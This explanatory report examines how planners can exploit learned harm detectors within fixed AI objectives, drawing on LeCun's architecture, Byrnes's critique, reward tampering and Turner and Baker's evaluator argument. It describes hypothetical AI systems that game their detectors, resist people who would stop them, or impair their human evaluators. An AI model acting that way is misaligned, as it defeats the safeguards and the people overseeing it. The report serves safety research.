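# Optimization pressure on learned harm detectors inside a fixed AI objective

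## What is fixed, what is learned, and what the planner searches over

A planning system in artificial intelligence decides what to do by predicting the results of many possible actions and scoring each prediction against an objective, usually a number, called a cost, that the system tries to keep low. Some designers would place the objective in a module that later training cannot alter, so that the system can keep learning about the world without changing its purpose. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an architecture with such a module in 2022, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarizes his proposal.

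A fixed objective is easy to write when a sensor measures the thing that matters, but no sensor measures harm. A rule such as "penalize harm to humans" therefore has to call a detector, a model trained on labeled examples to score how strongly harm is present in a situation. The planner then searches for actions that the detector scores low, and some of those actions may still harm people. This report examines whether a strong planner will find such actions, and what the fixed objective still protects if it does. The answer depends on which parts of the system are code, which are learned, and which quantities the planner can vary.

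### One decision, part by part

Five parts of the system matter here. The encoder, a learned network, turns raw observations such as camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers. The world model, also learned, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The fixed objective module computes the cost of a predicted state. The critic, which continues to train, estimates future cost. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

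Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table while a child plays on the floor. The encoder compresses the camera image into a latent state. In one simulated task in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), this state was a list of 544 numbers. The planner proposes a sequence of, say, twenty small movements. Before the robot moves, the world model predicts the state that would follow the first movement, then uses that prediction and the second movement to predict the next state, and so on to the twentieth. The objective module computes a cost from the predicted states, the critic adds its estimate for whatever follows, and the planner revises the sequence and tries again. When the search ends, the robot carries out the first few movements of the lowest-cost sequence,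 then takes a new image and replans, because prediction errors build up over a long sequence. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to revise the sequence. A sampling planner draws many candidate sequences, runs each through the world model, and draws the next batch near the best ones. Because the learned parts are differentiable, a gradient-based planner can compute how a slight change to each action would change the cost, then move all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it.

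For a task with a harm rule, the cost of a plan is

J(plan) = task cost + λ × D(predicted states)

where D is the harm detector's score, added up over the predicted states, and λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much a unit of detected harm counts against getting the job done. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, uses the same form, a task objective plus "guardrail" costs on every predicted state.

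In an invented example where λ is 10, a route close past the child has a task cost of 2 and a harm score of 0.3, so J is 5. A detour behind the child has a task cost of 3 and a harm score of 0.01, so J is 3.1, and the planner correctly takes the detour. A third route carries the pan directly over the child's head. It is short, so its task cost is 1.5. An accurate detector would give it a harm score of 0.9, for a J of 10.5. If the detector mistakenly gives it 0.02, J is 1.7 and the planner picks it, even though the rule and the arithmetic are both correct.

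| Part of the formula | What it is | Code or learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| The plus sign, and the instruction to make J small | The rule itself | Code |
| λ | A number that an engineer chose | Code |
| Task cost | For example, the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal state | The distance formula is code; the states it compares come from learned weights |
| D | The harm detector | Learned weights, which engineers can freeze |
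| Predicted states | Output of the encoder and the world model | Learned weights, which may go on changing |

So only a small part of J is code. Engineers can freeze D and store it next to the code, in memory that no training process can write to, but this also preserves the detector's learned mistakes. The task cost is partly learned too, because its one line of code compares two lists of numbers whose meaning the encoder determines.

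### Why a force limit can be coded and harm cannot

"Force on the gripper above 50 newtons" is easy to write as a program that compares a force sensor's reading with 50. For the robot to respect the limit when planning, its learned world model must also predict that reading. But the limit's definition is not learned, so anyone can check afterwards whether the force exceeded 50 newtons.

A designer can't write "a person is being harmed" as a comparison between measurements, because the same needle in the same arm may be a vaccination or an assault. Robotics has long used coded safety rules, but Nakamura and colleagues explain that while "do not hit the table" can be expressed as a distance between two positions, liquid spilling from a container has no such expression in the usual coordinates. The researchers therefore collect observations, label them safe or unsafe, encode them, and adjust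 a classifier's weights until safe latent states score above zero by some margin and unsafe ones score below it. This classifier is a working example of D, with the sign reversed.

Spills are still an easy case because a labeler can see them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) collects common-sense constraints that are too many to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. A picture of the peanuts doesn't show the guest's allergy, so a detector can detect the harm only if the latent state includes that information.

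*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways AI systems go wrong by accident, argues that sophisticated reward functions will have to refer to abstract concepts, and that these will probably have to be learned by neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, found by search or made on purpose, to which a learned model gives a confidently wrong output. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda, made by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labels the original correctly but labels the altered version a gibbon with high confidence, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Both images look the same to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper, reports that every number in the image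 was changed by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose every input shifts by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every shift then raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A color image 224 pixels on a side contains about 150,000 numbers, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by about 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

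Random noise of the same size barely changes the output, because its upward and downward effects cancel. The error appears when something selects the change for its effect on the output. A detector can therefore pass every test on naturally occurring scenes and still fail on many other inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they look convincing but fail on inputs that have low probability in the data.

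A planner can vary only the actions, so it can reach only the latent states that the world model predicts for some sequence of actions. This rules out many inputs that someone editing pixels could produce. But the planner's changes need not be small or invisible, and a predicted state need not be physically possible. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a gradient-based planner selects actions solely to improve the objective, whether or not they resemble anything in the training data. An adversarial plan, which the system predicts will succeed but which fails when the robot carries it out, can arise without an attacker.

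### Three ways for a low cost to be wrong

In the first kind of failure, the detector misjudges a state that the world model predicted correctly. For example, the world model correctly predicts that the soup will land on the child's arm, but D outputs 0.02. Perhaps every burn in the training data showed a face in pain, and here the pan hides the face.

Sometimes a detector errs because the encoder discarded information it needed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if an encoder maps two situations to the same latent state, any detector using that state must treat them alike. If an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, the detector will be wrong about one of them. A better classifier cannot fix this. A second encoder that works from the original image can recover information the first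 one discarded, but it cannot recover information the camera didn't capture.

A wrong prediction by the world model is a separate failure. For example, the world model predicts a level pan and the detector correctly rates a level pan as harmless, but in reality the soup spills over the rim. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that a world model can "hallucinate" in situations unlike its training data, making the safety estimates built on its predictions too optimistic. Agrawal and colleagues measure the error as the actual distance to the goal after a plan is carried out, minus the distance the world model predicted.

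The critic can also be at fault if it misestimates costs that lie beyond the last predicted state. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of candy upward from the bottom. For a moment nothing has spilled, but the robot can no longer prevent a spill. If the planned sequence ends at that moment, the world model and the detector are both right, and only an estimate of later costs could penalize the plan.

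An engineer with a recording of the failure can often tell the cases apart by encoding what really happened and comparing it with the prediction. A mismatch points to the world model. If the two agree and D is low where people see an injury, the fault lies with the detector or its encoder. If the prediction and D were both accurate up to the end of the sequence and the injury came afterwards, the critic was wrong. Real failures may combine these errors, since a plan that leads to states unfamiliar to the world model also gives the detector unfamiliar inputs. The distinction still matters because the repairs differ. For example, more labeled burns will not help a world model that wrongly predicts a pan will stay level.

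The planner compares only totals, so it makes no difference which of these places an error comes from. Out of many plans, the one with the lowest total tends to be one whose total is too low, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

### Reward tampering

All of this can happen while the code runs as written, the camera shows what is in front of it, and D returns the number its weights produce. Reward tampering, by contrast, is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two kinds. An agent can alter the reward function, for instance by exploiting a bug that lets it run its own code on the computer that keeps the score. It can also alter the function's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it used a fault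 in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that tampering is possible because every objective has some physical form, such as a file on a computer.

A fixed objective module is a reasonable answer to the first kind, partly because the file is locked and partly because the planner scores imagined futures with its current objective. If a plan deletes the harm rule and then injures someone, the planner still scores the injury under the current rule, so the deletion gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues call this principle current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function).

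Tampering with inputs is harder to separate from fooling a detector. For example, the robot might tape a picture of an empty kitchen over its own camera. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw observations. If the robot has kept track of a child in the kitchen, it then gains nothing from the picture. An objective computed from latent states is a version of this remedy. But the reward function must interpret the belief states accurately, or the agent can "game" it by entering states that the function misinterprets, so this defense against tampering still relies on the detector.

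### Searching for inputs and training the representation

Optimization pressure, meaning how hard a process selects for a good score, can act on a detector in two ways. One is planning, where every weight stays frozen and only the actions vary. The pressure grows with the number of candidates the planner tries or the number of gradient steps it takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this as an uneven match between a potentially powerful agent and a static object that cannot respond. Still, the search does not change the detector, so the detector's errors were there beforehand, and an engineer who finds one can add it to the training data for the next version.

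Training changes the weights. If the encoder or the world model keeps learning, the numbers that D receives can change meaning while D stays the same. In a minimal example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input now rewards the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed.

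In that example, the reward function's input drifted without anyone optimizing against the function. The pressure is greater if D's score is part of what training tries to lower. Training can then shift the encoder's weights until an injured child gets a low harm score, without changing any plan. This is possible in designs where every module is differentiable. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the gradient of the cost can pass back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". Planning uses the gradient to change actions, and learning uses it to change weights.

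A detector's exposure to optimization pressure depends on where engineers attach it, and Mootz and colleagues compare three existing arrangements. In the first, a classifier sits on top of a frozen world model, so the only pressure comes from search, but the world model cannot keep learning. In the second, safety labels are part of the world model's own training. This pushes the encoder to keep information about danger, but it also ties the detector to a representation that other training goals shape. In the third, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels feeds the detector, so the world model can change without affecting it. This third detector uses the current camera image and the proposed next action. It has no image of the future to encode, so it can veto a step but cannot supply the D in J for states twenty movements ahead.

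For a detector that does score imagined states, Everitt and colleagues mention another way to keep the objective stable while the predictive model learns, which is to pair each update to the model with a matching update to the reward function. A person or a training process would then have to keep rewriting the module that was supposed to stay fixed.

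## A frozen harm detector inside LeCun's immutable cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) calls the fixed objective module the "intrinsic cost". The module computes a single number, which he describes as the agent's momentary discomfort. The number is high for something like pain and low or negative for something like pleasure. The module's input is a latent state, either the encoder's estimate of the present or the world model's prediction of a possible future. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the number low over the long run.

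Inside the module, one submodule handles each basic drive. The trainable critic has submodules too, and the total cost of a latent state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + … + uₖ ICₖ(s) + v₁ TC₁(s) + … + vₗ TCₗ(s)

Each IC is a fixed submodule of the intrinsic cost, each TC is a submodule of the critic, and the u's and v's are weights.

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't elaborate, but one danger is that a training process able to change the cost function could lower the cost most quickly by making the function return zero for every state. The agent would then have no reason to do anything.

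The critic learns from the intrinsic cost. A memory stores each state the module scores, along with the time and the score. The critic later retrieves a past state and adjusts its weights to predict the score that followed. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people, so an agent's upbringing affects only the trainable part. Any error in a fixed submodule also becomes a training target for the critic. If the submodule wrongly scores a situation low, the critic learns to expect a low cost from it.

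### Drives with and without a sensor

LeCun's examples of drives range from battery charge to empathy. They differ in what an engineer would need in order to compute them.

| Drives that LeCun lists | What could measure them |
|---|---|
| Avoiding force overloads, dangerous heat, high power use and low battery | A sensor reading |
| Standing up, for a legged robot | Joint angles and body height |
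| Curiosity about new situations | For example, the error of the world model's own predictions |
| Avoiding dangerous tools | A detector that recognizes the tools |
| Seeking human company and praise, sharing people's joy, disliking their pain | A detector trained on human judgments |

For the drives in the first row, immutability works as LeCun intends. If the submodule reads the battery gauge directly, learning elsewhere can't change what "low battery" means. The social drives in the last row are the ones that would make the agent considerate, but LeCun mentions them in a few phrases without explaining how to compute them.

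### What the configurator can change

The architecture also contains a configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task. It chooses the weights u and v so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If it sets the weight on human pain to zero, the human-pain submodule still computes the right number, but it no longer affects any plan.

LeCun sees part of this risk. He suggests that the configurator should adjust only the weights of the intrinsic cost, because more complex control could make the basic drives, including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails", hard to manage. Engineers could go further and set a minimum weight for the guardrail terms. LeCun also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

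The configurator can also affect the module's input without changing any of the detector's weights. It primes perception to extract whatever the current task requires. A robot primed to find cutlery might encode less about the child on the floor, and the harm detector would then score a latent state that contains little information about the child.

LeCun describes a fast mode in which a policy module maps the latent state straight to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns to imitate plans that a slower search has already found. If one of those plans scored well only because a detector wrongly rated it harmless, the policy could learn to repeat it without any further search.

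### Guardrail costs in LeCun's later talks

In slides for a 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun defines guardrails as immutable objective terms that ensure safety. He attaches them to every level of a hierarchical planner, from "go to Paris" down to single movements, and concludes that they can make AI systems "safe by construction". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, his examples in a 2025 LinkedIn post included broad guardrails, such as empathy and subservience to humans. He also listed simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Even the knife rule requires the robot to recognize people and knives.

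In April 2026, LeCun presented the plans of his company, AMI Labs, in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026). The slides no longer use the word "immutable", but the design still applies guardrail costs to the predicted latent states, and the system searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails".

"Subject to" suggests a strict limit, which would reject any plan whose harm score is too high. The 2022 formula instead adds the costs together, so a large gain on the task can outweigh a moderate harm score. Suppose the soup-carrying robot rejects every plan with a harm score above 0.1. It then discards the route close past the child, which scores 0.3, however much time that route would save. But it still allows the route over the child's head, because the faulty detector scores that route at 0.02.

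The 2024 slides are relevant to whether a planner could fool a guardrail, though they don't discuss the problem in those terms. LeCun lists several problems still to solve, including learning cost modules and preventing bad plans in parts of the space where the world model is uncertain. He proposes solving the alignment problem by trial and error, with tests in sandboxed systems, and compares designing objectives to making laws.

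Trial and error is a reasonable way to find a detector's mistakes, but it fits poorly with a module that nobody may modify. If engineers take the 2022 rule against external modification literally, they have to find every serious mistake before they freeze the module. If they may replace the module later, the objective is immutable only for the AI system, and safety depends partly on how quickly people notice a failure and respond.

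### Byrnes's Prosociality Score Model

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, tries to fill in the missing details. He presents his version as a guess at what LeCun might have in mind, because LeCun's paper is so brief on the subject.

In Byrnes's reconstruction, a robot first moves around roughly at random while engineers record video and audio from its camera and microphone. Paid labelers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. The ratings are combined in a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain. Engineers train a neural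 network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict this average from any frame. They then freeze its weights and put it inside the intrinsic cost module, next to terms for drives such as hunger and curiosity. Because the module computes a cost, a high prosociality score has to lower its output.

Some bad outcomes would get a high score even if the network predicted the labelers' ratings perfectly. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, delirious, they thank it for continuing. Suppose each question has a weight of one fifth and the pain rating is subtracted. A pleasant family dinner with ratings of 6, 7, 9, 2 and 1 gets (6 + 7 + 9 + 2 − 1) / 5, or 4.6. The drugged ward, with four 10s and a 1 for pain, gets 7.8. The detector predicts all five ratings correctly, but the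 questions are poor substitutes for human welfare.

Better questions might rule out the drugged ward, but they wouldn't remove the errors a network makes on inputs unlike its training data. Byrnes's more technical argument is about these errors.

### Two generalization problems, both adversarial

The argument concerns two learned models that must work out of distribution, on inputs unlike their training data. The Prosociality Score Model learns from a limited set of labeled frames but has to score whatever the AI perceives later. The critic learns from intrinsic costs the AI has already experienced but has to estimate the cost of plans and situations that have never occurred.

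Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the AI itself searches for the cases in which the models fail. In his example for the detector, an AI watches films of happy people, which trigger the Prosociality Score Model although nobody in the room is happy. Watching them lowers the AI's cost, so it starts making its own films. While adjusting the settings in a video editor, it finds that certain texture changes push the score abnormally high. The edited films are adversarial examples for a frozen network inside the AI, and the AI plays them in a loop.

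This can happen without the world model making a wrong prediction. The film exists, the camera records it accurately, and the network computes what its weights imply. The AI does not need to see those weights either, since it can try a setting, observe the score and try another. Byrnes adds that once people might want to turn the film off, the AI has a reason to stop them, which makes the situation adversarial in the ordinary sense.

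For the critic, he imagines an AI capable enough to invent new technology. Its possible actions could change the world in ways unlike anything it has experienced. Among so many options, any plan that the critic wrongly assigns a very low cost will stand out in the search. The AI would rate such a plan as excellent, though a person would say it exploits an error in the critic.

Repairing the detector would not correct the critic's errors, and a perfect critic would still reproduce the detector's errors in its predictions. Byrnes mentions one way around both problems, which is for engineers to understand the trained critic's internal workings well enough to check the AI's motivations directly. The intrinsic cost would then not have to be perfect.

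An obvious remedy is to penalize anything unfamiliar. LeCun suggests something similar in his 2024 slides, where a cost module learns to assign low cost to observed trajectories. Unfamiliar plans would then have a high cost by default. Byrnes sees some promise in keeping an AI close to familiar situations but doesn't know how to make it work. He argues that the simplest versions would also cripple the AI's ability to learn new things and do research. That limit would probably be acceptable in a household robot, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a system meant to invent a better solar cell.

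Byrnes also doubts that engineers can patch these failures one at a time, even with a reproducible test case. This is his main practical disagreement with LeCun's trial-and-error approach. Sandbox tests might find most of the detector's serious errors if only a few dozen are within the planner's reach, but if each repair leaves many others, the tests mainly reveal those the sandboxed planner was strong enough to find. Byrnes's examples are thought experiments and can't settle which is true, though researchers have since measured failures in planners that search inside released world models.

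### If the module reads latent states

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's module receives latent states from perception and the world model rather than raw video, which changes some of the examples. A good encoder might represent "a screen showing happy people" quite differently from "happy people", and it might discard the textures that made the film effective. A detector trained on latent states could then learn to give the film a low score.

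Byrnes accepted that the detector's problem might become less severe, but he saw no reason for it to disappear and maintained that both problems remain. He also expected labeling to become harder, because latent states may include information about how the AI conceives of what it sees. For example, someone may be physically comfortable but psychologically distressed. The label should perhaps be "good" if the latent state represents the comfort and "bad" if it represents the distress, but a labeler cannot easily tell which it represents.

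For recorded scenes, labelers can judge the original video, and engineers can attach each label to the corresponding latent state, as Nakamura and colleagues do with their safety classifier. But if the configurator primes perception differently for different tasks, the same video can produce several latent states. Some of these may omit the distress, and a single label for the video would be wrong for them.

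Imagined futures are even harder to label, because LeCun's preferred world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the latent state of a future scene without generating an image of it. When the planner finds a future with a suspiciously low harm score, researchers have no picture to show a labeler. They can train a separate decoder to turn latent states into images, as the 2024 slides show for one video model. But the decoder is another learned model, and it may output an image of an ordinary kitchen for a latent state that no real kitchen would produce.

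In another comment, Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, recalled that LeCun's idea was to train separate networks to translate latent states into readable text, though he could not find this in the paper and said he might be misremembering. People would then have to understand only the translations, not the inner workings of the world model. Leventov did not know how to begin training these networks alongside the critic, but he thought engineers could solve that. A translation network would have the same weakness as a decoder, because it could mistranslate the unusual states that a search for low cost tends to find.

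Byrnes ended his reply with a different difficulty. The latent variables change as the world model keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost module is supposed to stay the same. He wrote that he was confused about how this could work.

### A rotation that silences the alarm

To see why this is a problem, suppose a latent state has only two numbers, and a frozen harm detector with weights (1, 0) raises an alarm if their weighted sum exceeds 0.7. The encoder represents one harmful scene as (1, 0), so the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the alarm goes off.

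Further training now rotates the whole latent space by 60 degrees. The same scene becomes (0.5, 0.87), its score falls to 0.5, and the alarm does not go off. The first number now has a different meaning, even though the objective, the detector's weights and the threshold are unchanged. In this example, any rotation beyond about 46 degrees silences the alarm.

The world model need not become any less accurate. Write P(s, a) for the old prediction of the next state from state s and action a, and R for the rotation. A new predictor can undo the rotation, apply the old predictor, and rotate the result:

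P_new(x, a) = R P(R⁻¹x, a)

If s′ is the actual next state in the old coordinates, the new error is the distance between Rs′ and R P(s, a). Rotation preserves distances, so this equals the old error, the distance between s′ and P(s, a).

The usual training goals don't prevent such a change. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how the encoder learns its representation while the predictor learns to work within it. The goals favor latent states that are informative and easy to predict, but they don't determine what each number in those states represents. SIGReg, a training method in LeCun's 2026 slides, pushes the latent states toward a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, and rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged.

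The robot would also perform ordinary tasks, such as carrying soup to the table, as well as before. A task cost that measures the distance between the predicted state and a goal state gives the same result after the rotation, provided that the new encoder processes both. An engineer who monitored only prediction error and task success would therefore see nothing wrong. False alarms might provide a clue, because a harmless scene at (0.5, −0.87) used to score 0.5, but the rotation moves it to (1, 0), where it sets off the alarm.

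Each time the harmful scene occurred, the frozen detector would wrongly record a low cost, and the critic would learn to predict that cost. The memory would also contain older latent states in the previous coordinates, so the critic would learn from two incompatible sets of data.

The 60-degree rotation is a hypothetical example of a change that training permits. An encoder that continues training from its existing weights may change much less. If the encoder is retrained from scratch, nothing pushes it to reproduce the old coordinates. Real changes are also unlikely to be pure rotations, which makes them harder to undo.

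The drift in this example is undirected, but training would push the score downward if the gradient of the cost also reached the encoder. Engineers can prevent that push by blocking the gradient between the cost module and the encoder during learning, though the undirected drift would remain.

### Four ways to attach the detector

Engineers can respond to drift by choosing which parts to freeze. Four designs are possible, and each keeps something different constant.

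| Design | What stays constant | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector on raw sensor data | The score of any given camera image | Direct scoring of imagined futures |
| Frozen encoder and frozen detector | The score of any given image and any given latent state | New distinctions in perception |
| Trainable encoder, frozen detector | The detector's weights | A reliable link between a scene and its score |
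| Detector retrained along with the encoder | The labeled examples and the training procedure | An objective that training cannot alter |

Byrnes's original reconstruction is a detector on raw sensor data. Changes to the encoder cannot affect it, but it also cannot use anything the encoder has learned, such as the memory that a child went behind the counter a moment ago. A JEPA produces no images of the future, so the detector can only score what the camera shows now. The critic could make planning possible again by learning to predict those scores from latent states. The agent's plans would then depend on the critic, which is trainable and has to judge situations it has never seen.

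Freezing the encoder together with the detector removes the drift. The predictor can still learn new facts about how the world behaves, but it has to express them in the old representation. If the encoder never learned to distinguish a new kind of medical device from a toy, the predictor cannot account for the difference. This limitation may be minor for many purposes. LeCun's 2024 slides report that DINOv2, an image model, classified 86.5 percent of images correctly on the ImageNet benchmark when researchers froze its features and trained only a simple classifier on top. However, this result concerns ordinary photographs and is weak evidence about states that a planner has selected for their scores. The configurator would also have to leave the frozen encoder unchanged.

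If a learned detector supplies one of the drives in the 2022 paper, the most literal reading of the paper is a trainable encoder with a frozen detector. This is also the weakest of the four. Training can't rewrite the detector, but it can produce the same effect by changing the detector's input. In the rotation example, an audit that compared the module with its original copy would find no difference.

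In the last design, engineers re-encode the labeled scenes and refit the detector after each update to the encoder. In the example, refitting would give the weights (0.5, 0.87), and the harmful scene would score 1 again. The engineers have to keep the original recordings, because stored latent states would be out of date. They can also add newly discovered failures to the labeled set. But the fixed part of the objective is now the labels and the refitting procedure, so anyone who can alter those can alter what the AI pursues. Each refit may also introduce new errors, and engineers would have to repeat their safety tests every time.

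A designer could combine two of these, for example by using a retrained detector to compare imagined plans and a frozen detector on the camera feed to veto the next movement. A harmful plan would then have to get past both, but detectors trained on the same labels may well share some mistakes.

None of the four removes the search problem. A frozen encoder and detector can be wrong about scenes nobody has tested, even if they still work as they did on the first day.

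### Leventov's case for slow updates

In his comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov argued that mutable and immutable parts are a false dichotomy. He wrote that an "immutable" module is one that learns very slowly, when engineers replace one version of the AI with the next. He said engineers should revise the intrinsic cost with governance and caution, and could slow down changes to the world model as well. The critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the AI would then have time to adjust to each change. He suggested that the representation at the highest levels of the world model might have to stay nearly constant over any five-year interval.

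Suppose the 60 degrees in the rotation example come as sixty updates of one degree each. If nobody adjusts the detector, the harmful scene's score declines slowly and falls below 0.7 at the forty-sixth update, so slow updates alone only delay the failure. But if engineers encode a set of reference scenes after every update, they will see the score fall to 0.94 by the twentieth and can refit the detector long before the alarm fails. Leventov is right that slow updates under supervision can keep the parts aligned, at least for scenes like those in the reference set. Real training may change how other scenes are encoded while leaving the reference scenes' encodings the same, so the set has to cover the kinds of harm that matter.

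This is a serious drawback for LeCun's project, because his 2026 slides define intelligence by fast adaptation to new situations. A robot could still quickly learn low-level details, such as the weight of a particular pan, but it could not quickly form a new high-level concept, which it may need to recognize some new hazards.

Slow updates also give little protection against a planner's search, because the planner may compare thousands of plans in the time a committee takes to approve one change. Once it finds a plan that fools the detector, it can keep exploiting the error until the next version. Cautious governance requires long intervals between versions, which delays the repair of known exploits. A designer could allow emergency patches, but people would then be changing the objective quickly and under pressure, which Leventov's caution was meant to avoid.

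In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to Byrnes, Leventov (2023) proposes an additional safeguard called the Altruism Controller. This module would record how much the pro-social terms of the cost contribute to a decision, compared with terms such as power and resources. For example, economy of movement might normally dominate when a robot opens a cabinet, and human happiness when it plans a whole day. If a day's plan depended unusually strongly on the robot's own resources, or if the context were entirely new, the controller would trigger a higher-level review or cause the planner to be reconfigured.

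Such a controller could catch a plan that openly sacrifices people for battery charge. It is less likely to catch one that fools the detector, because that plan would score very well on the pro-social terms. In Byrnes's film example, nearly all of the benefit would appear to come from human joy. The controller might still react to the situation, but it would be responding to its unfamiliarity rather than measuring altruism.

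Leventov also suggests giving the AI direct access to data from brain implants, so it could infer unhappiness from neural activity instead of faces. This would bring harm closer to something a sensor can measure, but a model would still have to learn which neural activity indicates unhappiness. For the broader problem, he proposes adding components to the critic to evaluate whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology and scientific reasoning. He concedes this is much easier said than done. Byrnes replies that even if only one person's opinion of sound reasoning counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

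## A planner that maximizes a diamond detector

Byrnes's film-making AI finds a single input that fools its detector. In 2022, AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that a strong planner would find such inputs for practically any evaluator. In their thought experiment, an AI has the harmless goal of producing as many diamonds as possible. One part of the AI proposes plans, and a second part, the evaluator, estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The AI then carries out the plan with the highest estimate.

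Turner and Baker conclude that this agent searches for inputs that fool the evaluator. If the evaluator is a learned diamond detector, the top plan may produce objects that set off the detector more strongly than any diamond does. A group of people who study each plan for 5,000 years would be no safer as evaluators, because some plan may include actions that impair their judgment and lead them to give it a huge score. Turner and Baker expect the same problem with goals as simple as petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, and they take this as a sign that the problem is the design, not the difficulty of the goal.

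The agent does not alter the evaluator, so this is not reward tampering. LeCun's planner has the same structure, except that it minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a score.

### What the argument assumes

The plan space has to be large enough to contain plans that fool the evaluator, which is a reasonable assumption. A robot that chooses among ten options for each of twenty movements has 10²⁰ possible plans, and an evaluator that errs on one plan in a trillion would err on a hundred million of them.

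The planner also has to find these plans, which depends on computing power and search method, and the evaluator has to remain exploitable. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 percent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

These assumptions imply that the winning plan's score will probably be too high, but the plan could still be good. If a plan is predicted to produce a million diamonds and produces half a million, the error is enormous, but the owner still gets half a million diamonds. Whether selecting for errors ruins the outcome depends on how large the errors can get and which plans have them.

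### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each plan has a true value V, and the evaluator reports a score

U = V + X

where X is the evaluator's error. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all plans.

Variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The best of 1,000 plans therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

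E[V | U = u] = u / 2

The winning plan has a true value of about 2.3, but the evaluator overestimates it by about 2.3. This overestimate, known as the optimizer's curse, arises even though the evaluator was unbiased before the planner chose.

Still, a true value of 2.3 beats about 99 percent of all plans. The evaluator's errors do reduce the benefit of searching, since a perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth 3.2. Searching more plans helps further, and the best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth 3.4. A noisier evaluator reduces the benefit without reversing it. If the errors have standard deviation σ, true value makes up 1/(1 + σ²) of the winning score, so with σ = 2 the best of 1,000 plans scores 7.2 and is worth 1.4.

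The decision analysts who named the curse also proposed correcting for it by shrinking each score toward the average, with noisier scores shrunk more. Here that means halving every score. The agent then expects the right amount, but it picks the same plan because the order of the scores stays the same. Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are known to be noisier than others. Turner and Baker reply that the noise estimates may also contain mistakes, and that a wide search would find those too.

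### Errors with heavier tails

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when they are less rare. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, or formally if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

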